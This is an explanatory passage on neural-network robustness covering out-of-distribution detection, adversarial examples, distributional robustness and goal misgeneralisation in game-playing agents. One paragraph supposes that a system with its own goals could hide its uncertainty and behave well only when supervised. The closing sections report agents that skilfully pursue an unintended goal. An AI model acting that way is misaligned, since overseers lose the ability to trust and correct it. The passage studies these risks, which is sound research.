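Robots provide a more direct measure, because a misread scene leads to a failed task. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) tested models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. The models were trained on ordinary scenes, then tested under four kinds of visual change that were absent from training. The paper's own method, DILL, succeeded in 69.1% of attempts on average, 11.4 percentage points more than the best existing model, although that model did better than DILL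 with new backgrounds and lighting.

When the researchers trained a standard model on the same altered images but kept its usual training objective, it did worse than DILL under all four kinds of change. This suggests that the objective can matter as well as the data. However, the result comes from the method's developers, and DILL still failed in nearly a third of attempts. A success rate also doesn't show whether a robot failed because it was clumsy or because it skilfully did the wrong thing.

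## Whether a network can recognise unfamiliar inputs

Developers can't train a system on every condition it will meet, so they want it to recognise unfamiliar ones. It could then abstain, ask a person for help, or take a safe action such as stopping. An ordinary classifier can't do this because it has to pick one of its labels. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), a doctoral thesis, attributes the first fatal accident in an autonomous vehicle to overconfidence, because the system mistook the white side of a truck for bright sky.

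### Confidence far from the training data

The obvious sign of uncertainty, a low probability for the network's top answer, can be missing when an input is unfamiliar. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that for a very common kind of network, this probability approaches 100% as inputs get further from the training data. These networks are built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. They divide the space of inputs into a finite number of regions and compute a linear function in each.

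Suppose someone multiplies an input *x* by a larger and larger number α. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can't come back to it. Since there are finitely many, the scaled input must eventually stay in a single region, where the score of each class *k* is

*f*ₖ(α*x*) = α · *s*ₖ + *a*ₖ

The slope *s*ₖ and the constant *a*ₖ no longer change. The network turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. For two classes with slopes 2 and 1 and constants of zero, the probability of the first class is

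*e*^(2α) / (*e*^(2α) + *e*^α) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−α))

The probability is 0.73 at a scale of 1, 0.993 at 5 and 0.99995 at 10, whether or not *x* resembles anything in the training data. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, only means that the probability reaches these values at larger scales. If the constant is 1,000, it reaches 0.99995 at a scale of 10,000.

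The theorem requires that, within any region, the linear functions for different classes have different weights, which is almost always true of a trained network. It also requires that inputs can grow without limit. Pixel values can't, so Hein and colleagues tested images separately. They multiplied random noise until a CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1, and then set every out-of-range value to the nearest permitted one. The resulting images were valid but showed no object, and the network was more than 95% confident about 99.9% of them.

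Some classifiers give low-confidence predictions on unfamiliar inputs. In a radial basis function network, each unit's response weakens as the input gets farther from that unit's stored example. Far from all the examples, the class scores are nearly equal, so the predicted probabilities are too.

### Drift towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found something that looks like the opposite. As inputs became less familiar, predictions often moved towards one fixed answer, the best a network could give without looking at the input:

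*f*\* = the *f* that minimises (1/*N*) Σᵢ *L*(*f*, *y*ᵢ)

Here *y*₁ to *y*_N are the training labels. For a classifier with the usual logarithmic loss, *f*\* gives each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training data, so each of ten equally common classes gets 10%. The pattern appeared with three losses and across eight datasets, including sketches, blurred faces and product reviews.

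Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to how signals pass through the layers. Training makes each layer's weights respond strongly to the few directions in which familiar inputs vary. An unfamiliar input produces activity that lies mostly outside those directions, so each layer passes on less of it. The output then comes mainly from the biases, constants that the network adds at every layer, and together these approximate *f*\*.

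The two results are compatible because they concern different changes to the input. Hein and colleagues' theorem applies as an input is scaled up without limit, while Kang and colleagues rotated, blurred or replaced images and kept the pixels in their normal range. Suppose the layers pass on so little that the slopes for two classes differ by only 0.01 in some unfamiliar direction. The network is then 50.2% confident at a scale of 1 but 99.995% confident at a scale of 1,000.

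With ordinary images, the drift occurs but is often incomplete. Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network averaged 94.9% confidence on its own test images, 80.0% on photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset, and 82.5% on noise. Full drift would have lowered its confidence on the house numbers and noise to about 10%.

Sometimes the drift towards a constant prediction doesn't happen at all. When Kang and colleagues altered handwritten digits with Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack, the predictions moved away from the constant, and the activity inside the network grew instead of shrinking. The same thing happened without an attack when they added speckled noise to photos of faces and used a network to estimate ages. The estimates rose as the noise increased, perhaps because the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. The researchers say they can't yet predict when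 the drift will occur.

Networks' predictions tend to drift towards a constant as inputs become less familiar, and developers can use this drift by choosing what the network predicts. Kang and colleagues set up a task with a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten classes, a random guess scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average. A network trained to predict the reward for each option therefore drifts towards −3.5 for every label and 0 for abstaining, so it abstains more often on less familiar inputs. An ordinary classifier that always picks its most probable label never abstains. This is a weak baseline, because a developer could also have the classifier answer only when its confidence exceeds 80%, the break-even point. But that rule works only if answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time on unfamiliar inputs.

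### How detectors work

An out-of-distribution detector scores each input for familiarity and rejects those below a threshold. The standard baseline, from *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), uses the highest softmax probability as the score. According to the paper, this probability is a misleading measure of confidence because it is often high for wrong answers. Detection, however, only requires it to be lower for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones.

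ODIN and outlier exposure both refine the network's confidence score. ODIN divides the class scores by a large constant and shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that raises confidence, which tends to raise it more for familiar images. Outlier exposure trains the network to give every class equal probability on a large collection of unrelated images.

Other detectors measure distance inside the network. For each class *c*, the developer records the average activity μ_c of a hidden layer and the covariance Σ, which describes how that activity varies within classes. The Mahalanobis distance of an input with activity *h* is then

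min over *c* of (*h* − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − μ_c)

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ scales each difference relative to the usual variation. If one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and another has a standard deviation of 0.1, a shift of 1 is unremarkable in the first but is ten standard deviations in the second.

The thesis on confidence instead perturbs a network's weights, but only in directions that leave its answers on the training data unchanged to a first approximation. If such changes alter the answer to a new input, the training data did not determine that answer. This directly tests for the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues found by retraining networks from different seeds. Doing it well for large networks takes a lot of computation, which the thesis tries to reduce.

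Researchers usually report two numbers. The first is the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. The second, AUROC, is the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gets 100%. Neither number depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. When they are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if it does well on both measures, as with the detector of malicious programs.

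### Why likelihood can mislead

A more principled approach is to train a generative model, which learns how probable each possible image is, and reject images to which it assigns a low probability. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this can fail badly. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured how many bits per pixel value it needed to encode other images, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. It needed 3.46 bits for new CIFAR-10 images but only 2.39 for images of house numbers, which were not in its training data. Each image has 3,072 values, so the model gave a typical house-number image a probability density about 2^3,300 times as high as that of a typical new CIFAR-10 image.

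The same reversal occurred with two other types of generative model, and when a model trained on pictures of clothing was tested on handwritten digits. It did not occur in the other direction, when a model trained on house numbers was tested on CIFAR-10.

A bell curve in many dimensions shows how this can happen. Suppose familiar inputs are lists of 3,072 independent numbers, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is highest at the list of all zeros, but a random list is almost always about 55 away from it, because there is far less space near the centre than further out. Unfamiliar lists with a standard deviation of 0.5 lie closer to the centre, so a perfectly accurate model of the familiar inputs gives them a higher density than familiar lists, by about 0.54 bits per number, even though it would almost never generate such a list.

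Nalisnick and colleagues traced the reversal in a simplified version of Glow to the variance of the two sets of images and the curvature of the model's density. On this account, house numbers score highly because they vary less. A detector that rejected inputs with unusually high or low density would catch them, but it would miss an unfamiliar image with ordinary density.

### What no detector can learn

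A detector divides all possible inputs into those it accepts and those it rejects. It will miss any new kind of input that falls entirely on the accepted side. The developer can't determine where the boundary should be from familiar examples alone, so every detector relies on some assumption about how unfamiliar inputs will differ.

Detection is also limited when new inputs overlap with old ones. If 30% of the scans from a new hospital machine are indistinguishable from old ones, a detector that accepts 95% of old scans must accept at least 28.5% of the new ones. In the extreme case, the inputs look exactly as before and only the correct answers have changed, as with the borrowers whose loans became risky when interest rates doubled. A detector that examines only the inputs cannot detect this kind of change.

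Training on sample outliers helps if the later ones are similar. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, prove a bound for this case that closely resembles Ben-David and colleagues' bound on classifiers:

error on new outliers ≤ best achievable error + error on training outliers + ½*d*

Each error also counts familiar inputs that the detector wrongly rejects. The last term, *d*, measures how much the ranking of the available detectors differs between the two kinds of outlier. A developer can't calculate it without examples of the outliers the system will meet later.

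A two-dimensional example shows what *d* can hide. Suppose familiar points and training outliers fill two discs of radius 1 whose centres are 3 apart, and each detector accepts everything within some distance *r* of the familiar disc's centre. Every *r* between 1 and 2 separates the two discs. If later outliers lie between 1.2 and 1.4 from the familiar disc's centre, a detector with *r* = 1.1 rejects all of them and one with *r* = 1.5 rejects none.

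Hein and colleagues' method for reducing overconfidence had a similar limit. They trained networks to give every class equal probability on noise, including noise adversarially altered to raise the network's confidence. For a CIFAR-10 network, average confidence fell from 82.5% to 10% on noise and from 80.0% to 26.3% on images of house numbers. It was still 76.4% on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like CIFAR-10's but show different objects.

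### Attacks on detectors

An attacker can also target the detector. Chen and colleagues altered familiar images to lower the network's confidence and unfamiliar ones to raise it, changing each pixel value by at most one brightness step out of 255. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images that each detector accepted, averaged over six collections, when the familiar images came from CIFAR-10.

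| Detector | No attack | Attack with ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 51.67% | 99.98% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 31.01% | 89.75% |
| ODIN | 25.76% | 93.45% |
| Outlier exposure with ODIN | 4.17% | 99.02% |
| ALOE with ODIN | 4.48% | 41.59% |

Under attack, the best ordinary detector had an AUROC of 34%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Chen and colleagues' method, ALOE, applies adversarial training to both the familiar images and the sample outliers. It recovers much of the loss while keeping almost all of the network's clean accuracy. But against attacks with a budget of 4/255, half of what researchers normally allow on CIFAR-10, it still accepted 78% of the unfamiliar images as familiar.

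A detector might still be useful against attackers who aim only at the classifier. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues tested 16 detectors that can be added to a finished network and judged all of them inadequate (*Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, 2024). On CIFAR-10, the softmax baseline accepted 99.3% of images altered by PGD, which is unsurprising because PGD pushes the network towards high confidence in a wrong answer. The best detector, based on Mahalanobis distance, accepted 47.8%. Against DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the label, the baseline did better. It accepted 39.8% of the images and the Mahalanobis detector accepted 54.0%, probably because an image that has only just crossed the decision boundary leaves the network nearly undecided.

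Researchers disagree about whether a detector should reject these images. Chen and colleagues count a slightly altered photograph of a dog as familiar, because it still shows a dog, and would leave the classifier to deal with the mistake. That definition is reasonable, but it doesn't help someone who relies on the detector to catch the classifier's errors.

### Caution as a safety method

Some AI safety researchers want to build systems around the ability to recognise unfamiliar conditions. They argue that developers would probably not release a system that had done harm in training, so if it does harm later, a likely reason is that conditions have changed. Developers cannot train a system on every possible situation, and some situations are ambiguous however well it generalises. Suppose a robot learns to make coffee on an uncluttered counter and then finds a vase in the way. Its training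 is equally consistent with breaking the vase being good, bad or irrelevant. A person could watch for such cases, but constant supervision becomes impractical with many systems, so the researchers want the system itself to recognise when it is unsure and ask.

Some theoretical results support this approach. Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell proved in 2025 that a learner allowed to consult a mentor can avoid irreversible errors, approach the mentor's performance over time and ask for help less and less often. Most earlier guarantees assumed that a learner could try everything and recover from any mistake. Sarah Liaw and Plaut later proved a related result without a mentor, under stronger assumptions, for a learner that always has a safe action available. Having a safe action is a more realistic assumption for a chatbot, which can often safely do nothing, than for a car in the fast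 lane.

In 2024, Tu Trinh and colleagues tested detectors of unfamiliar inputs on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand wall during training, so an agent could learn to seek the wall instead of the coin. When the coin was moved, sophisticated detectors were worse at deciding when to ask for help than a simple rule of asking after a long time on a level without finishing it. The scenery in the new levels was familiar, and only the link between the coin and the wall had changed. Such changes matter most for misalignment, and detectors developed on images of house numbers and noise are poorly suited to catching them.

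The approach also assumes that the system cooperates. A system with goals of its own could hide its uncertainty, or use its ability to recognise changed conditions to behave well only when supervised. Supporters of the approach accept this, and propose caution as part of training, not as a way to catch a system that is already misaligned. They want the system to be uncertain about its objective, which would give it a reason to ask for guidance.

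They also exclude faults already present in training, which developers either leave unfixed or never see because they are rare. They exclude harm that several systems cause together although each behaves safely alone, and most privacy problems, which have little to do with changed conditions. Excluding rare faults is a large omission, since these faults barely affect ordinary test scores.

### Whether language models know when they are likely to be wrong

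A model is calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time. Plaut and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models are well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after their initial training on text, but not after the further training that turns them into chatbots. Answers to which the chatbots gave higher probabilities were still more often right.

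A model's confidence can be useful for some purposes even when it is miscalibrated. If a chatbot is right 80% of the time when it reports 99% confidence and 60% of the time when it reports 90%, its confidence is too high, but a developer can measure this and have the model abstain below 99%. That threshold may not suit other kinds of questions, and a multiple-choice test doesn't show how well a model judges a long answer or a plan. The thesis on confidence argues that larger models and datasets reduce miscalibration without removing its cause, though it makes this point to motivate its own method.

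For agents, the decision to stop may matter more than the probability of a particular answer. Vamshi Krishna Bonagiri and colleagues found in 2025 that agents built on language models tend to carry on despite signs of danger. Instructing them to quit unless they could rule out harmful consequences raised their safety by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered their helpfulness by only 0.03. So these agents could recognise some risky situations but did not act on this by default, and such an instruction can't help with risks that an agent fails to recognise.

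## How far the two failures share a cause

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that failures caused by crafted changes and failures caused by new conditions are closely linked, at least when the new condition is random noise. They reasoned that if a network misclassifies even a few noisy copies of an image, it should also make errors very close to the image itself. The two problems can look separate because a detector that recognises most unfamiliar images can still fail when an attacker changes each pixel value by one brightness step.

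### From errors in noise to errors nearby

Take a photograph that a network classifies correctly, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Let μ be the share of noisy copies that the network gets wrong, and suppose that a flat boundary at distance *d* separates the photograph from the errors. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can push the image across it. That part is a single number from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. If Φ(*z*) is the share of the standard bell curve below *z*, then

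μ = Φ(−*d*/σ), so *d* = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33 and the nearest error is about 0.23 away. The noise typically has length σ√*n* for an image with *n* numbers, which is about 39 for an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 numbers. The nearest error is therefore about 167 times closer than a typical noisy copy. An attacker who spread a change of length 0.23 evenly over the photograph would move each value by about a seventh of a brightness step, while the noise typically moves each value by about 25 steps.

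On this account, adversarial examples are about as close as one should expect from a network that makes some errors in noise. Pushing them further away is hard, because for the nearest error to be 0.5 away at the same σ, the network could misclassify only about one noisy copy in 3.5 million. Training on noisy images doesn't bring the error rate close to that. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with noise of σ = 0.15, and it classified 99.9% of the noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

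Real boundaries aren't flat, but the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality covers error regions of any shape. If the network gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, with μ below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). For a given μ, a flat boundary keeps the errors farthest away, because scattered errors would be closer to more of the noisy copies. Gilmer and colleagues had proved a similar bound for points on spheres, while this one applies to noisy versions of real photographs.

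The theorem limits the distance from the noisy copies to the nearest error, but not the distance from the clean photograph. When σ is 0.1, nearly all the noisy copies of an ImageNet photograph are at a distance of about 39 from it, and in principle all the errors could be that far away too. Only measurement can show whether a network also makes errors close to the clean photograph.

### Measurements on real networks

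Ford and colleagues took test images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found, for each one, the amount of noise at which a network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies. They then used projected gradient descent (PGD) to search for the misclassified input nearest to the clean image. For most images, the noise level and the distance to the nearest error found were related roughly as they would be if the network's decision boundary were flat.

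In one example, a network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" when σ was 0.08. The formula predicts a "poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. When any wrong label counted, PGD found an error 0.024 away, so a prediction based on one label can greatly overestimate the distance to the nearest error.

Adversarial training and training on noise both made the CIFAR-10 network more tolerant of noise and moved its errors further from clean images. Training on noise improved noise tolerance more, while adversarial training moved the errors further. The adversarially trained network also departed most from the flat-boundary prediction, with errors further away than its noise tolerance implied. Its resistance to attacks therefore didn't come only from better noise tolerance.

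The link also gives developers an easy way to check defences. Ford and colleagues tested several that were already known to rely on misleading gradients, including JPEG compression and random resizing, and none improved accuracy on noisy images. The test doesn't involve an attack, so a defence can't pass it by making gradients useless. Ford and colleagues recommended that researchers who propose defences also report results on corruption benchmarks such as ImageNet-C.

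Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network was an exception, because it resisted small adversarial changes without becoming more reliable in noise. With noise of σ = 0.3, it was right only 78.2% of the time, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It appears to have learned to treat every pixel as either black or white, which removes small changes but not large ones.

### One formula, different sets

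Distributionally robust optimisation puts both problems into a single formula. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, describe it as minimising the worst-case loss over all distributions close to the training distribution, or over a list of groups:

min over θ of max over *Q* in *U* of E[*L*(θ, *x*, *y*)], with (*x*, *y*) drawn from *Q*

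The set *U* contains every distribution the developer wants the network to handle. If *U* contains only the training distribution, the formula describes ordinary training.

For adversarial training, *U* contains every distribution made by changing each training image by at most ε per pixel while keeping its label. In the worst of these distributions, each image has the worst permitted change, so the formula becomes the min-max objective that Mądry and colleagues used.

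For group-robust training, *U* contains every mixture of the named groups, such as cows on grass and cows on sand. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the groups' losses, so it is highest when the mixture contains only the worst group.

*U* can also contain every distribution in which no input is more than, say, 20 times as common as in training. A classifier that is wrong on 5% of training inputs could then be wrong on every input in use, because 20 × 5% is 100%. But none of these distributions includes inputs that never occur in training, such as scans from a machine that no hospital had bought yet.

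Success on one set of images guarantees little about success on another. Changing each pixel by 8/255 can't turn grass into sand, so the set used for adversarial training doesn't include the cow on the beach. The groups of cow and camel photographs don't include any images with invisible changes.

Researchers can also specify *U* more easily for adversarial attacks than for out-of-distribution failures. A threat model defines it for an attack, but nobody can list all the conditions that a system will meet. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) notes that out-of-distribution generalisation is more abstract and lacks a comparable formal definition, and *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) still describes finding a principled way to analyse it as an open problem. Some researchers minimise the average loss over possible distributions instead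 of the worst-case loss, a formulation that *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (2023) describes as popular.

Developers can also train a network on conditions that they can simulate. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes replacing small pixel changes with models of natural variation, such as lighting, weather and camera defects. Training could then prepare a network for difficult snow as well as difficult noise, but only for the kinds of snow that the simulation can produce.

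### Why fog gets worse when noise gets better

Ford and colleagues' results on corrupted CIFAR-10 images show where the two failures stop sharing a cause. The table gives accuracy averaged over five strengths of each corruption.

| Training | All corruptions | Shot noise | Glass blur | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.3% | 59.3% | 51.1% | 90.4% | 92.2% |
| Adversarial | 80.9% | 82.8% | 80.2% | 72.7% | 77.0% |
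| With Gaussian noise (σ up to 0.1) | 81.2% | 91.8% | 79.6% | 71.5% | 58.9% |

As in the RobustBench tests, adversarial training helped on average but lowered accuracy in fog. The adversarially trained network also did badly with contrast changes. Under the strongest change, its accuracy fell to 55.3%, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary network.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, explained this pattern by breaking images into spatial frequencies. High frequencies are fine detail that changes from one pixel to the next, and low frequencies are gradual changes across the whole picture. Random noise has much more of its energy in high frequencies than natural photographs do, while fog and contrast changes are mostly low-frequency. Ordinary networks rely on both. An ImageNet network given only high-frequency detail,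 which people can barely see, still reached over 50% accuracy.

When Yin and colleagues added noise one frequency at a time, the ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and noise training made networks much more robust at high frequencies but somewhat less robust at the very lowest. When the noise was confined to those lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the networks trained by those methods. This fits the idea that both methods make a network ignore fine detail and rely more on the broad patterns that fog disturbs.

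The frequency explanation is incomplete. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, and its accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Fog has structure that its frequencies don't capture, so training on one disturbance can fail to protect a network against another, even when the two are similar by a reasonable measure.

Robustness to noise can also be narrow. Ford and colleagues tested a noise-trained ImageNet network on photographs with strong Gaussian noise, and it classified 57% of them correctly. Its accuracy fell to 10% when the same kind of noisy images had been saved as compressed JPEG files, a change that a person can hardly see and that no attacker had searched for.

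### Shortcuts that survive an attack

Ilyas and colleagues showed that adversarial training makes networks give up one kind of shortcut, faint patterns. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that it can also make networks rely more on other shortcuts, such as backgrounds.

Relying on shortcuts can make a model more robust to adversarial attacks. Suppose a linear model predicts an outcome by giving a weight of 1 to one genuine feature. An attacker who can make a change of total length ε can move the prediction by ε. If three shortcut features carry the same information in training, the model can instead give a weight of ¼ to each of the four features. The attacker can then move the prediction by only ε/2, because the largest possible change is ε times the square root of the sum of the squared weights.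 But the model will now fail if the shortcuts stop matching the outcome.

This advantage disappears if the attacker has a separate limit of ε on each feature. The attacker can then move the prediction by ε times the sum of the weights, which is ε in both cases. But a shortcut that varies three times as much as the genuine feature needs only a third of the weight to make the same prediction, so an attacker can move that prediction by only ε/3. Moayeri and colleagues found that training with a per-feature limit increased reliance on shortcuts only when the shortcuts had a larger scale than the genuine features.

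They then tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks by pasting objects onto new backgrounds. A ResNet-50 trained against changes of length 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the backgrounds came from random classes instead of the object's own class, while an ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7%. Nine of the ten networks trained with a limit on total length lost more accuracy than their ordinary counterparts, but only five of the ten trained with a per-pixel limit did, so the effect depends on the kind of attack used in training.

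The same networks kept roughly the usual ratio of ImageNet-C accuracy to clean accuracy. By the same measure, they did worse on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of household objects in unusual positions and surroundings. Moayeri and colleagues attribute the difference to backgrounds, because ImageNet-C's corruptions preserve the link between object and background, while ObjectNet breaks it. But ObjectNet also changes the angle and viewpoint, so the pasted objects are clearer evidence about the effect of backgrounds.

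A shortcut can even help a network under attack, so a feature can be robust to small changes and still be the wrong one to use. When the researchers made a slight red or green tint in CIFAR-10 images match the class more often, networks became more accurate under attack on test images with the same tints.

### Crafted changes and natural shifts

Taori and colleagues made the broadest comparison, with 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. More accurate models usually do better on new data too, so the researchers first fitted a trend to ordinary models. They defined a model's effective robustness as

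ρ = accuracy on new data − accuracy predicted from its ordinary test score

A model has a positive ρ if it loses less accuracy than others with the same ordinary score. The researchers compared models' ρ on the rebuilt ImageNet test set with their ρ under artificial changes, and found a correlation of 0.24 for image corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. A model's resistance to attacks was therefore almost no help in predicting how well it would handle the new photographs.

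Even a real link could be hard to see in this correlation, because effective robustness on the rebuilt test set varied so little between models. Hardly any model had much of it, and the best of the more accurate models gained only 1 to 2 points.

Adversarial training did better on two other natural shifts. In one, the researchers scored each model on the worst of several nearly identical video frames. Adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points above the trend on one video collection and 4.9 on another. This test resembles an attack because it searches a small neighbourhood for an error. But the adversarially trained ResNet-50s were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the first collection than the ordinary ResNet-50, because their clean accuracy was lower.

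The second exception was a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. On these images, one adversarially trained model was 22.7 points above the trend and 5.7 points more accurate than the same model without adversarial training. Perhaps ignoring fine texture helps with drawings, which often keep an object's shape but lose its texture.

Taori and colleagues found that only larger and more varied training sets helped across several natural shifts, and the gains were inconsistent. They did not directly test whether such gains also protect against attacks, but the near-zero correlation gives no sign that they do. CLIP's varied training data made it much better on natural shifts, but it remained vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

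Researchers have also tested whether networks that resist attacks still do so on images unlike their training data. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, trained networks on several kinds of images and found that the networks were also robust on a kind not used in training. *Better the Devil you Know* (2019) reported that adversarially trained networks were much less robust when the attacker started from an image unlike the training data. The results may differ because Alhamoud and colleagues trained on varied images, or because the new images in one study were less familiar than those in the other.

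### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has added conditions to the relationship but has not restored a general link. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, studied when adversarial training increases reliance on a shortcut. In their model, training against attacks with a per-feature limit can reduce this reliance if the shortcut matches the label only moderately often, or if it matches very often but the genuine feature separates the classes more clearly. When the shortcut is both dominant and easier to use, adversarial training tends to increase reliance on it. The experiments used linear classifiers on artificial data with two features, so they show that each outcome is possible but not how common it is in real networks.

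Results on real data are also mixed. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025), a survey, reports that adversarial training can reduce accuracy on some out-of-distribution datasets, while *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports a benefit for bird recordings. The choice of perturbations seems to matter more than whether training is adversarial, which may help reconcile these findings. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Adversarial Training with Structured Priors* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that adversarial training beat ordinary training on DomainBed when the perturbations had a simple shared structure instead of being made separately for each image.

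The training data also matter. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) found that two methods of adversarially adapting an already trained CLIP model lowered its accuracy by about 50 and 45 points on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that an ordinary ResNet-50 had misclassified. The paper's own model was trained adversarially on varied data from the start, and it was at least as accurate as ordinary CLIP models on clean images. Adversarial training therefore does not have to cause such large losses.

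Some researchers now report accuracy on corrupted images as well as under attack, as Ford and colleagues had recommended. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) tests its method on corrupted images and natural shifts, with and without adversarial attacks. The method had the highest accuracy under attack in every shifted condition, but it lost proportionally less clean accuracy than full adversarial training on only three of five benchmarks.

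The evidence is thinner for language models. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) found almost no correlation between the two kinds of robustness in the smaller of two LLaMA 2 models, a negative correlation in the larger one, and a positive correlation in Mixtral, which is larger still. Three models are too few to tell whether size, design or chance explains the pattern. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, treats the two kinds of robustness as separate abilities that may conflict.

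### Chance and search

Adversarial examples and out-of-distribution failures both occur where the training data leave a network's behaviour undetermined or reward a rule that the developers didn't want. Because of this shared cause, each field can use methods from the other. Researchers who study attacks can find weak defences by testing them on noisy or corrupted inputs, and those who study changed conditions can use worst-case training once they can specify the changes they expect.

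How often a system fails on random inputs is a poor guide to how it will fare against an attacker, because only the attacker searches for the worst case. Suppose a network misclassifies one noisy copy of an image in a million when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. A developer who tests a thousand copies has a 99.9% chance of seeing no errors. If the decision boundary is flat, however, there is an error only 0.48 away from the clean image, and an attacker with the network's weights can follow the gradient towards it. The developer's test is good evidence that random noise will rarely cause errors, but almost no evidence about what a search will find. Developers also can't infer from a successful attack how often the network will fail in fog.

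## When skills carry over to new situations and the intended goal does not

Unlike a classifier, whose mistake ends with a wrong label, a system that acts can skilfully take many steps towards the wrong outcome. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. The warehouse robot that stacks parcels in a stairwell is an imagined example, but researchers have also produced real ones, mostly in small video games.

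The cause is much like that of a shortcut. Two goals earn the same reward in training, so the reward can't determine which one the system learns, and the difference shows only in new situations. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give an example small enough to check by hand. An assistant learns to book flights from Alice's past choices. It gives each flight the score

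θ₁ · cost + θ₂ · stops + θ₃ · night

where "night" is 1 for a night flight and 0 otherwise, and it looks for weights that explain what she chose. Alice's real weights are −1, −5 and −3. In one training example, she picks a non-stop night flight that costs 7 over a one-stop night flight that costs 4 and a one-stop day flight that costs 8. Her scores for the three are −10, −12 and −13. The weights 1, −5 and 2, which describe somebody who enjoys expensive night flights, give 9, 1 and 3, so they explain her choice equally well.

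Suppose the assistant learns those weights and later has to choose between two non-stop flights, a day flight that costs 3 and a night flight that costs 9. Alice would take the day flight, but the assistant books the night flight because it scores the night flight 11 and the day flight 3. Alice gave it no false information, but her choices weren't enough to determine what she wanted.

### A coin that is always in the same place

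In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, the game that Trinh and colleagues later used to test detectors. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. It earns 10 points for touching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand wall. The researchers then moved it to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the right-hand end.

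When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, they also tested the agent with an invisible coin. The agent scored almost the same, which suggests that it had mostly collected coins by accident.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably in the test. In the repeat experiment, an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. But a second game needed much more variety in training. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, the agent learned to go to the corner. When the researchers scattered the cheese over a region around the corner, the agent kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large.

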